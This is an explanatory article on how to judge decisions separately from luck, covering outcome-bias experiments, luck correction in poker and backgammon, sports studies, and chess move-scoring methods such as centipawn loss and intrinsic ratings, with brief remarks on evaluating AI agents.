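# Separating decision quality from luck: evidence from chess, poker and backgammon, and its use in judging AI agents

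## Decisions, outcomes and luck

Separating decision quality from luck means judging a choice by what could reasonably be expected of it at the time, regardless of what happened next. The problem arises wherever chance affects results, including in surgery, investment and sport. Players and researchers have studied it in unusual detail in chess, backgammon and poker, where the rules are fixed and the moves are recorded. People who test AI systems now face it too when they see how well a program did on a task and have to decide whether it acted well.

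The agent is whoever makes the decision, such as a player, a physician or a computer program, and the evaluator is whoever judges it. A decision is a choice among the actions open to the agent. The outcome is what follows, and it depends on the decision and usually on much else. *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008), a business-school textbook, separates decision factors, which the decision-maker controls completely, from chance factors, which the decision-maker can't control at all. Luck is the effect, good or bad, of chance factors on the result. Dice and cards are clear examples. An opponent's blunder also counts as luck, though a player who set the opponent a hard problem may deserve some of the credit.

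The distinction between a good decision and a good outcome is a founding idea of decision analysis, which applies probability theory to practical choices. Stanford professor Ronald Howard coined the term to bridge theory and practice after a participant in a General Electric seminar asked whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste, according to *Engineering good decisions*, a tribute from his old department, Stanford MS&E. McNamee and Celona, whose book draws on Howard's insights, argue that good decisions must sometimes end badly in an uncertain world, so it makes no sense to punish people for them or to reward people for bad decisions that turn out well. They make an exception for routine decisions with little uncertainty, where a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision.

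The distinction between decision quality and luck is old. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote Antoine Arnauld complaining in 1662 that people fail to tell fortune from wisdom, and they note that by 1984 the psychologist Ward Edwards was calling the distinction "a very familiar elementary point". Yet people still judge decisions by their outcomes. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and poker players call it "resulting", as the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) points out.

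### A bet worth taking

Suppose an agent can take a bet that wins 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 10. The bet's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2. Declining is worth 0, so accepting is better by 2. Accepting is still the better decision even if the agent loses, which happens 40% of the time.

Decision quality is how close the chosen action's expected value comes to that of the best action available. Taking a bet worth +2 when one worth +3 was available is an error of 1, whether the bet wins or loses. If every option loses money on average, choosing the one that loses least is a perfect decision.

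The best action is not always the one most likely to win. A poker player who must pay 10 for a one-in-five chance at a pot of 90 will usually lose, but should still pay because the expected gain is 0.2 × 90 − 0.8 × 10 = +10. The National Academies guide is therefore a little imprecise when it describes the correct poker decision as the one with the highest probability of winning. Expected value, however, treats every unit won or lost as equally important. This is unreasonable when somebody's house is at stake, so decision analysts then replace money with a utility scale that reflects the agent's attitude to risk. In most games, the points or chips can serve as the scale.

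An evaluator who sees the results of the 0.6 bet but doesn't know the odds learns little from one win. If the evaluator initially thought it equally likely to be the good bet or one that wins only 40 percent of the time, a win raises the probability that it is the good bet from 50 to 60 percent. Even after ten of the 0.6 bets, the agent will be behind about 17 percent of the time and level another 20 percent.

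It also takes many bets to distinguish a good bet from a lucky one by its average result. A single result has a standard deviation, a measure of how widely results scatter around their average, of about 9.8. The average of *n* bets scatters less, with a standard error of 9.8 divided by the square root of *n*. A common rule of thumb is to take an average seriously once it is two standard errors away from zero. For a bet worth +2 on average, that typically takes about 96 bets, though roughly half of all runs that long will fall short. If the bet won 51 times in 100, it would be worth +0.2, and the same test would take about 10,000 bets.

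An evaluator who knows the odds needs one bet, and needn't wait to see how it ends.

### What the agent could know

Everything above leans on the figure 0.6, and it is fair to ask whose figure that is. Howard held that a probability describes a person's state of knowledge, as Stanford MS&E recounts, and is not a fixed property of the world. Imagine that the bet concerns a card already lying face down on the table. Nothing about the card is uncertain any more, and somebody who had peeked would know that the bet was worth either +10 or −10. For the agent, who hasn't peeked, it is worth +2, and that is the number by which to judge the agent. (If peeking was free and allowed, the agent did make a mistake, but the mistake was betting without looking.)

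Baron and Hershey sort information by who has it. Actor information is what only the decision-maker knows at the time, judge information is what only the later evaluator knows, and joint information is what both know. The outcome is normally judge information. The decision-maker could not have used it when choosing, so it has no direct bearing on how good the decision was.

Baron and Hershey describe how an outcome can be indirect evidence of a decision's quality. An evaluator who doesn't know what the agent knew can treat the outcome as a clue. With no other information, it is reasonable to suspect that a space-shuttle accident came from bad decisions. An evaluator can also learn the odds from outcomes over a series of similar cases. For example, drawing cards from an unknown deck reveals something about its share of red cards, but drawing with replacement from a deck known to be ordinary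 reveals nothing. An evaluator who already knows the odds and what the agent knew can learn nothing more about the decision from its outcome.

### Three games and their luck

Chess has no dice or cards, and both players see the whole board. In principle, every position has a definite value under perfect play, so all the uncertainty comes from the players' limits. Luck can still affect the result, because a player can make a losing move and win when the opponent misses the right reply, or beat a stronger opponent who happens to be tired that day.

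Backgammon adds dice but no hidden information. Before each roll, both players and any observer know the position and the exact probability of every throw. An evaluator can therefore judge a decision using the same information the agent had, but working out how much each position is worth is still hard.

Decisions are harder to judge in poker, because each player holds cards that the others can't see. In *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues give an example from two-player Texas Hold'em, in which players combine two private cards with five shared ones. Alice holds a pair of jacks and Bob holds the six and five of hearts. Alice raises and Bob calls. The first three shared cards include two more sixes, and Bob wins a large pot with three sixes against Alice's two pair.

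Zinkevich and colleagues conclude that Alice played better, although Bob won the money. Alice had a large advantage when the first bets went in, but the shared cards then gave Bob the better hand. On the last round Alice checked and called where a typical player would have bet, so she lost one bet less than players normally lose in that situation. Bob's first call was perfectly reasonable for someone who couldn't see Alice's pair of jacks, though it looks terrible to anyone who can see both hands, since he would have folded had he seen the jacks. For this reason, the researchers reject comparing a player's results with what the player would have won had the opponent's cards been face up, a benchmark that poker players find tempting. Anyone does better with the cards face up, so no agent could meet that standard.

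Strong poker players also randomize deliberately. A player who always bluffed with the same hands would soon become predictable, so a strong player bluffs with some hands only some of the time. The limiting case is an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. When a player using such a strategy is caught bluffing, the player had chosen how often to bluff, but whether to bluff on that occasion was decided at random.

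To measure luck in poker, Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, treated chance as another player whose moves are the cards. They estimated how much of the variation in winnings those moves explain alone, using about 150,000 hands played against the poker program DeepStack, 45,000 of them by professionals. The cards alone typically explained between 0 and 2 percent of the variation in winnings per hand.

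Cloud and Laber's figure measures how far a given order of the deck would favor one side on average if the same people played it many times. It leaves out the players' own randomizing and the ways in which cards and bets combine, so it doesn't show that poker is 98 percent skill, and Cloud and Laber warn against reading it as a measure of total luck. They compare poker with rock-paper-scissors, which has no deck. Someone who picks evenly among the three throws gets a random result every time, yet the measure of chance is zero, even if a random device replaces the opponent. The poker figure also rests on a neural network's estimate of the cards' effect, and it would be too low if the network missed part of that effect.

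### Scoring decisions and correcting results

To judge decisions despite noisy results, evaluators can either score each decision against a reference and ignore the result, or keep the result and correct it for luck.

Scoring is the natural method for chess. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, compares his version to "Solitaire Chess", an old magazine feature in which readers chose a move at each turn of a real game and collected points that a strong player had assigned to the options. Regan uses a chess engine, a program that gives positions numerical values, to assign the points. A common, related measure is centipawn loss, the gap in hundredths of a pawn between the move played and the engine's choice. One advantage of scoring moves is that it gives a larger sample than counting results. A professional might play only 50 games in a year, but at about 30 important decisions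 a game, those games supply 1,500 moves to score.

Scoring a decision requires an evaluator that can value both the action taken and the alternatives. Regan asks for engine analysis deep enough to be stronger than the player. For example, an evaluator that wrongly puts the chance of winning the 0.6 bet at 0.45 will value the bet at −1 and mark every acceptance as an error. Scoring more acceptances won't help, because the evaluator will repeat the same mistake each time.

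Correction starts with the result and removes some of the luck from it. In duplicate bridge, several pairs play the same deals, and each pair's score is compared only with the scores of others who held the same cards. Zinkevich and colleagues point out that this corrects only for luck in the starting position, and that people can't reliably forget a deal in order to replay it from the other side. Their method instead calculates a correction using a value function, which is any rule that estimates how good a situation is. At each chance event, the evaluator subtracts the value of what happened from the result and adds the average value of what could have happened. Statisticians call this kind of correction a control variate.

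This correction is attractive because, as Zinkevich and colleagues prove, the corrected result is right on average whatever the value function, provided that the chance probabilities are correct. In the bet, suppose the evaluator knows the odds but uses poor values of only +5 for a win and −5 for a loss. The average of those values is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = +1. The corrected result is then 10 − 5 + 1 = +6 after a win and −10 + 5 + 1 = −4 after a loss. Six wins and four losses in ten still average +2, but the scatter is halved, so 24 bets give the same precision as 96 uncorrected ones. With accurate values of +10 and −10, the corrected result would be +2 every time. With the poor values reversed, so that a win is −5 and a loss is +5, the average would still be +2, but the scatter would grow and the evaluator would need about 216 bets for the same precision.

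The correction can be wrong if that proviso isn't met. An evaluator who wrongly assumed even odds but used the accurate values would get a corrected result of exactly 0 every time. Correction also gives less detail than scoring, because it estimates how well an agent does on average against the opponents it faced but doesn't identify which decisions were mistakes. It can't be used in chess, which has no dice or cards with known odds, and where the probability of an opponent's blunder isn't known.

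The two methods therefore require different things of an evaluator who is weaker than the agent. If a club player's judgment is the reference for a strong chess player, a move the club player would reject is scored as an error, and the evaluator can't tell from the score whether it was a mistake or a sign of the stronger player's skill. Correcting outcomes for luck takes much less skill, because a weak evaluator with a crude value function can still get the right average from enough games. But it requires known odds. In backgammon and poker these follow from the dice and the deck, whereas an AI agent repairing software or negotiating a contract is affected by many chance events whose probabilities nobody knows. Human and AI overseers increasingly have to judge systems more capable than themselves, often with neither a stronger reference nor known odds, and how much of either method they can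 still use is an open question.

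## How knowing the result changes judgement of a decision

Evaluators who know the odds of a bet don't need its result to judge the decision to take it, but they still let the result influence them. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this in five experiments. They described a decision, gave evaluators all the relevant information the decision-maker had, and varied the outcome.

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician went ahead. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, the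 gap averaged 0.70 points. Each student rated both versions of a case, and many said they had repeated their earlier answer from memory, so the true effect may be larger.

Bets leave less room than medical stories for readers to suspect that the person deciding knew something they weren't told. In another experiment, 40 people judged choices between sums of money, knowing that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the chooser had no extra information. One man could take $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, people rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he turned it down. Taking the sure $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

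The last experiment paired the better decision with the worse result. Baron asked 111 students in his class on thinking and decision-making to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card paying each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version the classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is less than half red, but not after a red one. A classmate who switched after losing had therefore decided better than one who switched after winning. Yet of the 29 students who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

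Baron and Hershey suspected that a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. A death during surgery, for example, would make the risk of operating seem more important. When they asked people to rate the importance of each argument, they found this effect for physicians' decisions to operate but not for patients' decisions or for medical tests, so attention can explain only part of the bias.

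### A larger replication

Twenty students is a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, after registering their main hypotheses in advance. Each participant saw only one ending. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original, but the change of design makes the sizes hard to compare. Nobody in either study rated the bypass decision without hearing how it ended, so the results can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

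The two studies differ more on whether people think outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students this question. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had rated successes higher. In the replication, only 44 people said outcomes shouldn't count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success, by 0.64 standard deviations (with a wide margin of error, from 0.21 to 1.08). Most of the others thought the outcome should count. Judging by results is therefore consistent with what many people believe they should do.

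### Lucky goals and narrow defeats

Coaches and club boards have far more at stake than people rating an imaginary surgeon, and results in sport sometimes differ almost entirely because of luck.

Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied soccer shots that hit the frame of the goal. Of these, 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away, according to the researchers' article *Skill vs luck* in The Conversation. They compared scoring shots with misses taken from within 45 centimeters of the same place, and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. Sports journalists still gave the scorers much higher match ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. Better play after the goal didn't explain the difference.

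*Skin Tone Penalties* (Woo-Mora and Kamel, 2026), a study mainly about discrimination, found a similar jump in ratings produced by software. Across more than 76,000 shots from seven European leagues, narrowly scoring rather than narrowly missing raised a player's rating by about 0.57 standard deviations.

Some of this may be justified. A match rating can reasonably record what a player contributed, and a goal that goes in off the post counts as much as any other. The extra playing time is harder to defend, because a coach picking the next team needs to know how well the player is likely to play, and the way the ball bounced is almost no help in predicting that.

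Basketball offers a cleaner test, since the score shows how close a game was. The economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price studied NBA coaches in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2014). Teams that win by one point and teams that lose by one point have nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. Yet Price reports in *The Blame Game* (Behavioral Scientist), using data from more than 20,000 games, that coaches were 17 percent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Rounder figures in a BYU News release, *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, imply a larger gap, with changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. According to the release, the economists' model suggests that these hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team each season.

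The economists also looked at the opposing team's free throws, which a coach can hardly influence. When opponents made 80 percent rather than 70 percent, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters for the next game. The effect is tiny, but this kind of luck should not have affected the choice of starters at all. Meier, Flepp and Franck, in *Replication* (2023), found the same reaction to narrow losses in the NBA, women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though it had weakened over time in some cases.

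Coaches are also judged partly on luck. *Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) measured luck by injuries to opponents' key players, across five seasons in Europe's five biggest soccer leagues. Clubs were more likely to dismiss coaches who had less of this luck, especially when the team was falling short of its preseason target. Bad luck accounted for most of that pattern. Clubs therefore seem especially prone to punishing bad luck when they are in trouble, which is when they have the most reason to find out whether their coach is any good.

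### Resulting

Poker players have a practical reason to resist judging a decision by its result, because a player who changes strategy after every unlucky hand will soon abandon good strategies. Annie Duke, who trained as a psychologist before winning more than $4 million at poker, helped popularise the players' word for this habit, "resulting". In an interview with Nautilus, *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017), she objects to tying a decision's quality too tightly to its outcome, but she still treats outcomes as evidence. She can learn little about a driver from one car accident, but a lot from fifteen in a year.

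Duke's example is the end of the 2015 Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. The Seattle Seahawks were four points behind and one yard from a touchdown, with 26 seconds left. Their coach, Pete Carroll, called for a pass when most people expected a run, and an opponent intercepted it. Headlines called it the worst play in Super Bowl history. Duke thinks it was a good decision. The chance of an interception was 2 percent, according to an account of her 2019 talk at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school.

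To judge the call, an evaluator would need to know how often Seattle would have won after a pass and after a run. The 2 percent figure covers only one way a pass could end. Still, if a pass is intercepted one time in fifty, a single interception is little evidence that passing was a mistake.

Duke learned from a group of strong players who had a strict rule for discussing difficult hands. The person asking for advice described the cards, the betting and the opponents up to the moment of choice, but left out the choice and the result. Duke thinks that knowing either can sway a listener. Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column by the statistician Mark Otto, recounts how one of the players, Erik Seidel, cut Duke off the first time she opened with a story about bad luck, because there was nothing in it to learn from.

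Duke also made sure to review hands she had won. Otto explains that this is worthwhile because a bad decision does the most damage when it turns out well. People are rewarded for it, so they learn to repeat it.

### What reduces the bias

Knowing about outcome bias doesn't cure it, since the people who rejected judging by results still did it. But they gave that opinion after making their ratings, and a warning beforehand may do more. In research on lawsuits against auditors, simple instructions to evaluators appeared to counteract the bias. Aiyer and colleagues also cite 2016 work by Sezer and colleagues, in which drawing attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a rating reduced the bias. These findings suggest that what evaluators think about while judging matters, but they don't show that a general reminder to be fair would be enough.

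Another common suggestion is to write down the reasons for a decision before the result is known. Otto recommends a decision journal for personal choices and a shared log for projects, but cites no trial of either. A written record clearly helps stop people from later changing their account of what they knew. It is unlikely to solve the problem completely, because Baron and Hershey's evaluators already had an accurate account of what the decision-maker knew, and the result still affected their ratings.

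Hiding the result is the surest way to keep it from influencing an evaluator. Asking people to disregard a result they have already seen is much less effective. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, found that learning how an event turned out made people think it had been more likely all along. They were largely unaware of the change, so they overestimated what they would have known without being told. But hiding the result doesn't make anyone better at judging decisions, and it deprives some evaluators of their best evidence.

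### When a result is evidence

Outside experiments, people judging a decision seldom know everything the decision-maker knew. For example, a board reviewing a surgeon's decision may see only the patient's file, whereas the surgeon examined the patient, so the result is still useful evidence of whether the decision was good.

In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) examined when judging a decision by its results is justified. According to Lipshitz's reply, *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), they criticized research on the subject for failing to establish that the practice is a bias. Hershey and Baron had argued in 1988 that results are especially useful when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead the evaluator about what the decision-maker knew. Good reasons are usually easier to invent afterwards than a result such as a patient's recovery.

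Suppose that good decisions succeed 70 percent of the time and bad ones 40 percent, and that an evaluator has no idea which kind this one was. The evaluator starts at 50 percent and then sees a success. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the decision was good is now

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 64 percent.

A failure would have lowered the probability to 0.15 / 0.45, or about 33 percent. An evaluator who ignored the result would stay at 50 percent in both cases and discard useful information. One who jumped to 90 percent after a single success would give the result too much weight. On this view, the rise from 50 to 64 percent is sound reasoning, and the further 26 points are outcome bias.

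If the evaluator already knows that the decision was good, the starting probability is 1, and the same formula gives 0.7 / 0.7 = 1 after a success. A failure also leaves it at 1. This evaluator learns nothing about the quality of the decision from the result, so any change in the rating is bias.

Most evaluators can judge a decision, but imperfectly. For example, a reviewer who hasn't seen the result might classify both good and bad decisions correctly 80 percent of the time. If this reviewer calls a decision good, the probability that it was good rises from 50 to 80 percent. Seeing a success then raises the probability to 87.5 percent, whereas seeing a failure lowers it to about 67 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other reviewers, assuming that their mistakes are unrelated to the luck in the result.

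| How often the reviewer is right | Probability the decision was good, after a favorable review | If it then succeeds | If it then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 64% | 33% |
| 60% | 60% | 72% | 43% |
| 80% | 80% | 87.5% | 67% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.4% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With these success rates, a single failure should reverse the favorable verdict of any reviewer who is right less than two-thirds of the time, but barely change the confidence of one who is right 99 percent of the time. The rule against judging by results therefore applies fully only to evaluators who can judge the decision itself. The less evaluators can see or understand, the more weight they should give the result, whether they are junior doctors reviewing a specialist or people checking the work of a more capable AI system.

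Lipshitz objected that Hershey and Baron's criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. The ordinary version of this fallacy is to argue that because good decisions lead to success, a success must have come from a good decision. The calculation above avoids the fallacy by also accounting for how often bad decisions succeed and how common good ones are. If bad decisions also succeeded 70 percent of the time, a success would not be evidence of a good decision. If only one decision in ten were good, a success would raise the probability that the decision was good from 10 to just 16 percent. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias. That seems right, but it leaves open how an evaluator ought to judge.

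The argument weakens some of the evidence for outcome bias. A participant who read a few lines about a bypass operation might reasonably have suspected that the physician knew more than the description said, and so rated the decision lower after a death. That would fit the larger effect for physicians than for patients, though other explanations would fit too. The argument can't explain the roulette bets, where everybody knew the odds, or the coaches who reacted to their opponents' free throws. Jedelhauser and colleagues describe an experiment by Brownback and Kuhn in which evaluators could observe both effort and luck perfectly, so they didn't need the result to judge effort, but they still punished people for bad luck.

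The economist Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle applies the same reasoning to pay: an employer who can't observe effort directly should reward results to the extent that they are likely to reflect performance. Gauriot and Page present rewarding the lucky goals as a violation of this principle, since a shot that goes in off the post is no better evidence of the player's performance than one that bounces out.

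An imperfect evaluator could get the benefit of both approaches by judging the decision before seeing the result, writing the verdict down, and then adjusting it by a fixed amount once the result is known. That amount is hard to find because the figures of 70 and 40 percent would have to come from past decisions that somebody had already sorted into good and bad. An evaluator who needs the result because the decision is too hard to judge would have trouble sorting them.

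## Scoring chess moves against a stronger engine

In chess, an evaluator can judge a decision without waiting for the result, because engines now play much better than people. Elo ratings measure players' strength from their results. Most amateurs fall between 1000 and 2000, and grandmasters usually reach 2500 or more. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points, with a draw counting as half a win. *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play* (Regan and Biswas, 2013) gave ratings in the 3200s for engines running on ordinary computers, when the highest human rating had been Magnus Carlsen's 2872.

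### Centipawn loss, step by step

An engine searches possible moves and replies to a chosen depth and gives the position a value in pawns. A value of +1.00 means the player has an advantage worth roughly an extra pawn, and 0.00 means the engine rates the position as equal. To find a move's centipawn loss, an evaluator runs the engine on the position the player faced and subtracts the value of the move played from the value of the engine's preferred move. The evaluator then averages the losses over the game.

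The best possible score for a move is zero because, as the chess website Lichess explains, a strong move only preserves the winning chances the position already offered.

Suppose White plays four moves, with all values given from White's side. Between the third and the fourth, Black blunders badly.

| Move | Value of engine's choice | Value of move played | Centipawn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
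| 2 | +0.40 | +0.20 | 20 |
| 3 | +0.20 | −0.60 | 80 |
| 4 | +9.00 | +6.00 | 300 |

White's average loss is (0 + 20 + 80 + 300) / 4 = 100 centipawns, or one pawn per move. Three quarters of that comes from the fourth move, and without it the average would be 33. But White is still winning easily after the fourth move. The third move probably mattered more, because it turned a slight advantage into a disadvantage.

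### Why the raw average misleads

Errors look bigger than they are when one side is ahead, even by a little. *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* (Regan, Macieja and Haworth) found that strong players' average error was almost twice as large when they were about half a pawn ahead as when the position was nearly equal, and more than twice as large when they were half a pawn behind. This is unlikely to mean that masters play half as well with a small advantage. *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment* (Haworth, Biswas and Regan) suggests that people may notice differences only in proportion to the overall advantage, or that players who are ahead avoid risky lines. Engine values may also rise faster once a win is clear.

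One fix is to leave out decided positions. Regan's group excludes any position in which one side is more than three pawns ahead, along with the first eight moves, which players often know by heart. Another is to shrink losses as the advantage grows. The group weights each centipawn by 1 / (1 + *v*), where *v* is either side's advantage in pawns, so a centipawn at +1.00 counts half as much as one at 0.00. Adding up these weights between two evaluations gives a difference of logarithms. The fourth move in the example then has a scaled loss of ln 10 − ln 7 = 0.36. The third move takes the evaluation across zero, so its two parts add up to ln 1.2 + ln 1.6 = 0.65, nearly twice as much.

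A single blunder can also dominate a player's average loss. Most engines value checkmate at 1,000 pawns, so a player who misses a checkmate and allows one instead loses 2,000 pawns in one move. In an otherwise perfect game of 40 moves, the average loss would be 50 pawns per move. Regan's course notes, *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 4* (2025), describe a cap of 20 pawns, which lowers that average to half a pawn before any scaling.

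How much one large mistake should count relative to several small ones is partly a matter of taste. Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* considers a drawn game between Matthias Blübaum and Javokhir Sindarov from the 2026 Candidates tournament. Sindarov, playing Black, built up a winning advantage over several moves and then lost it in one. He scores slightly better than Blübaum under an ordinary average, but worse under one that gives more weight to large errors.

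Easy positions raise any player's score. A player who recaptures a piece because every other move loses gets the same perfect score of zero as one who finds a brilliant defense. Blübaum and Sindarov's game finished with a long, equal ending, and when the newsletter Chess Engine Lab removed everything from move 33 onward, Blübaum's accuracy on the Lichess scale fell from 95.5 to 92.8 percent. On the newsletter's own scale, which ranks a game against those of grandmasters, it fell from 69.7 to 21.7. Playing a weak opponent also raises a player's score, because the opponent's mistakes leave good moves that are easy to find.

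The last difficulty is that an engine's values are estimates, which change as it searches deeper. Many evaluators subtract the value after a move from the value before it. But the second search starts one move later and can reach further ahead, so a player may lose points for the best move only because the engine's estimate has changed. Valuing the played move and the best move in the same search avoids this. Searching deeper makes the values steadier but takes much more computing time. Haworth and colleagues report that the average error of better players seems to settle only at greater depths. Checking the values with a second engine helps less than one might expect, because engines tend to make the same mistakes.

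### From centipawns to winning chances

Lichess deals with lopsided positions by converting centipawns into a percentage before it compares moves. The published formula is

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1),

which simplifies to 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)). It gives 50 percent in an equal position, 59.1 percent with an extra pawn, 75.1 percent with three and 90.1 percent with six. Despite its name, Win% is better understood as an expected score in which a draw is worth half a win. Nobody wins half of their games from equal positions if many of those games are drawn.

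A second formula turns the drop in Win% into an accuracy score for the move:

Accuracy% = 103.1668 × exp(−0.04354 × drop in Win%) − 3.1669.

With no drop, this comes to 99.9999, so the formula does give a perfect move 100 percent. It reaches zero when a move throws away 80 percentage points and turns slightly negative beyond that, so a site has to cut the score off at zero. The four moves now look like this:

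| Move | Centipawn loss | Win% before and after | Drop | Accuracy | Loss on Regan's logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 52.8 → 52.8 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 53.7 → 51.8 | 1.8 | 92% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 80 | 51.8 → 44.5 | 7.3 | 72% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 300 | 96.5 → 90.1 | 6.4 | 75% | 0.36 |

The third move is now the worst on both scales. The fourth still loses a good deal on Lichess's scale, though Lichess describes a loss of 300 centipawns in a won game as largely irrelevant. It loses that much because the formula comes from games between players rated 2300 on Lichess, who sometimes fail to win from six pawns ahead. Grandmasters with plenty of time turn advantages into wins more reliably, so a steeper curve fits their results. Any conversion to winning chances therefore depends on whose games supplied the data.

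To score a whole game, Lichess takes a weighted average of the move scores, giving more weight to moves from stretches in which the Win% swung sharply. It then averages the result with the scores' harmonic mean, which low scores pull down strongly. Lichess says it tuned this formula to match what players feel their accuracy should be. That is reasonable for a website, but measuring a player's strength requires a scale tied to something outside the formula.

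### Intrinsic ratings

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) tied the quality of moves to the Elo scale. Regan and Haworth used the engine Rybka 3 to value nearly all the reasonable moves in each position, because a mistake means more when the alternatives were obviously better. If five moves are almost equally good and the rest are much worse, about 20 percent of players should choose each of the five, but if one move stands out, most players should find it.

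Their model replaces the player with a "fallible agent", an imaginary player who chooses at random but is more likely to pick better moves. For each move, the model takes the scaled difference *δ* between its value and that of the best move, using the logarithmic scale above. The probability of choosing that move is then

p(move) = p(best) raised to the power exp((*δ* / *s*)^*c*).

For the best move, *δ* is zero and the power is 1. For worse moves the power is greater than 1, which makes their probabilities smaller. The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines p(best).

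Two numbers describe the agent's skill. Sensitivity, *s*, governs how well the agent distinguishes between moves of slightly different value, and lower is better. Consistency, *c*, governs how reliably the agent avoids large mistakes, and higher is better. Regan and Haworth's figures for 2006–2009 were *s* = 0.092 and *c* = 0.491 for players rated about 2500, and *s* = 0.165 and *c* = 0.431 for players rated about 1600. The table applies these figures to an invented position with only three moves.

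| Value of move | Chosen by 2500-rated agent | Chosen by 1600-rated agent |
|---|---|---|
| +0.20 | 66% | 61% |
| +0.10 | 33.5% | 34.5% |
| −0.60 | 0.35% | 4.8% |

The two agents choose the best move almost equally often, but the weaker one makes the serious mistake about 14 times as often. Counting how often players match the engine's first choice would miss most of this difference. In the real games, agreement with the engine fell only from 56 percent for players rated 2700 to 43 percent for those rated 1600, while the average scaled error more than doubled.

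Sensitivity and consistency can also separate styles of play. In *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, Regan compares Anatoly Karpov, famous for exploiting small advantages, with Mikhail Tal, famous for wild attacks. They tied for first in Montreal in 1979. Karpov had better sensitivity, while Tal had better consistency, which Regan interprets as an ability to survive dangerous tactical positions.

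To connect these numbers to Elo ratings, Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players' ratings were close to the same round number, from 1600 up to 2700. For each level they found the values of *s* and *c* that best fitted the moves played. An evaluator can then reverse the process to rate a new set of games:

1. Value the available moves in each position with the engine.
2. Find the *s* and *c* that best fit the player's choices.
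3. Calculate how large an average error an agent with those values would make on a fixed set of reference positions.
4. Convert that error into a rating. In Regan and Biswas's version, the rating is 3475 − 13,896 × the average error.

For example, an expected error of 0.0561 pawns gives a rating of 2695, and 0.0917 gives 2201. Regan calls this an Intrinsic Performance Rating. Some games are much harder than others, so comparing raw averages would favor a player whose games happened to be quiet. The third step avoids this by estimating how both players would do in the same fixed reference positions.

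Regan and Biswas tested the method on world championship matches from 1972 to 2012, which they had not used to fit the model. The players' average intrinsic rating was 2739, close to their average official rating of 2741. Individual results varied widely. Vladimir Kramnik's 274 moves in the 2008 match gave an intrinsic rating of 2534, with a 95 percent range from 2246 to 2821. All 21,397 moves together gave 2728, with a narrower range of 2699 to 2756.

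### How much a move is worth as evidence

The 1,500 moves in a professional's year of 50 games aren't independent evidence, because players follow plans and one misconception can spoil several moves in a row. In an example from Regan's notes, Viswanathan Anand was so intent on advancing a pawn that he overlooked a blunder by Carlsen. To allow for this and for flaws in the model, Regan's group widens its error bars by a factor of 1.4, which loses as much precision as discarding half of the moves.

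Each move is also much weaker evidence of strength than a game. For world championship matches with 1,400 to 1,500 scored moves, the intrinsic ratings have a margin of error of about 110 points either way. Suppose a player plays 50 games in a year against equally strong opponents with known ratings, and half are draws. The standard error of the average score is 0.05, and under the Elo formula two standard errors correspond to about 70 points. By this rough calculation, the year's results measure the player's strength at least as precisely as the year's moves.

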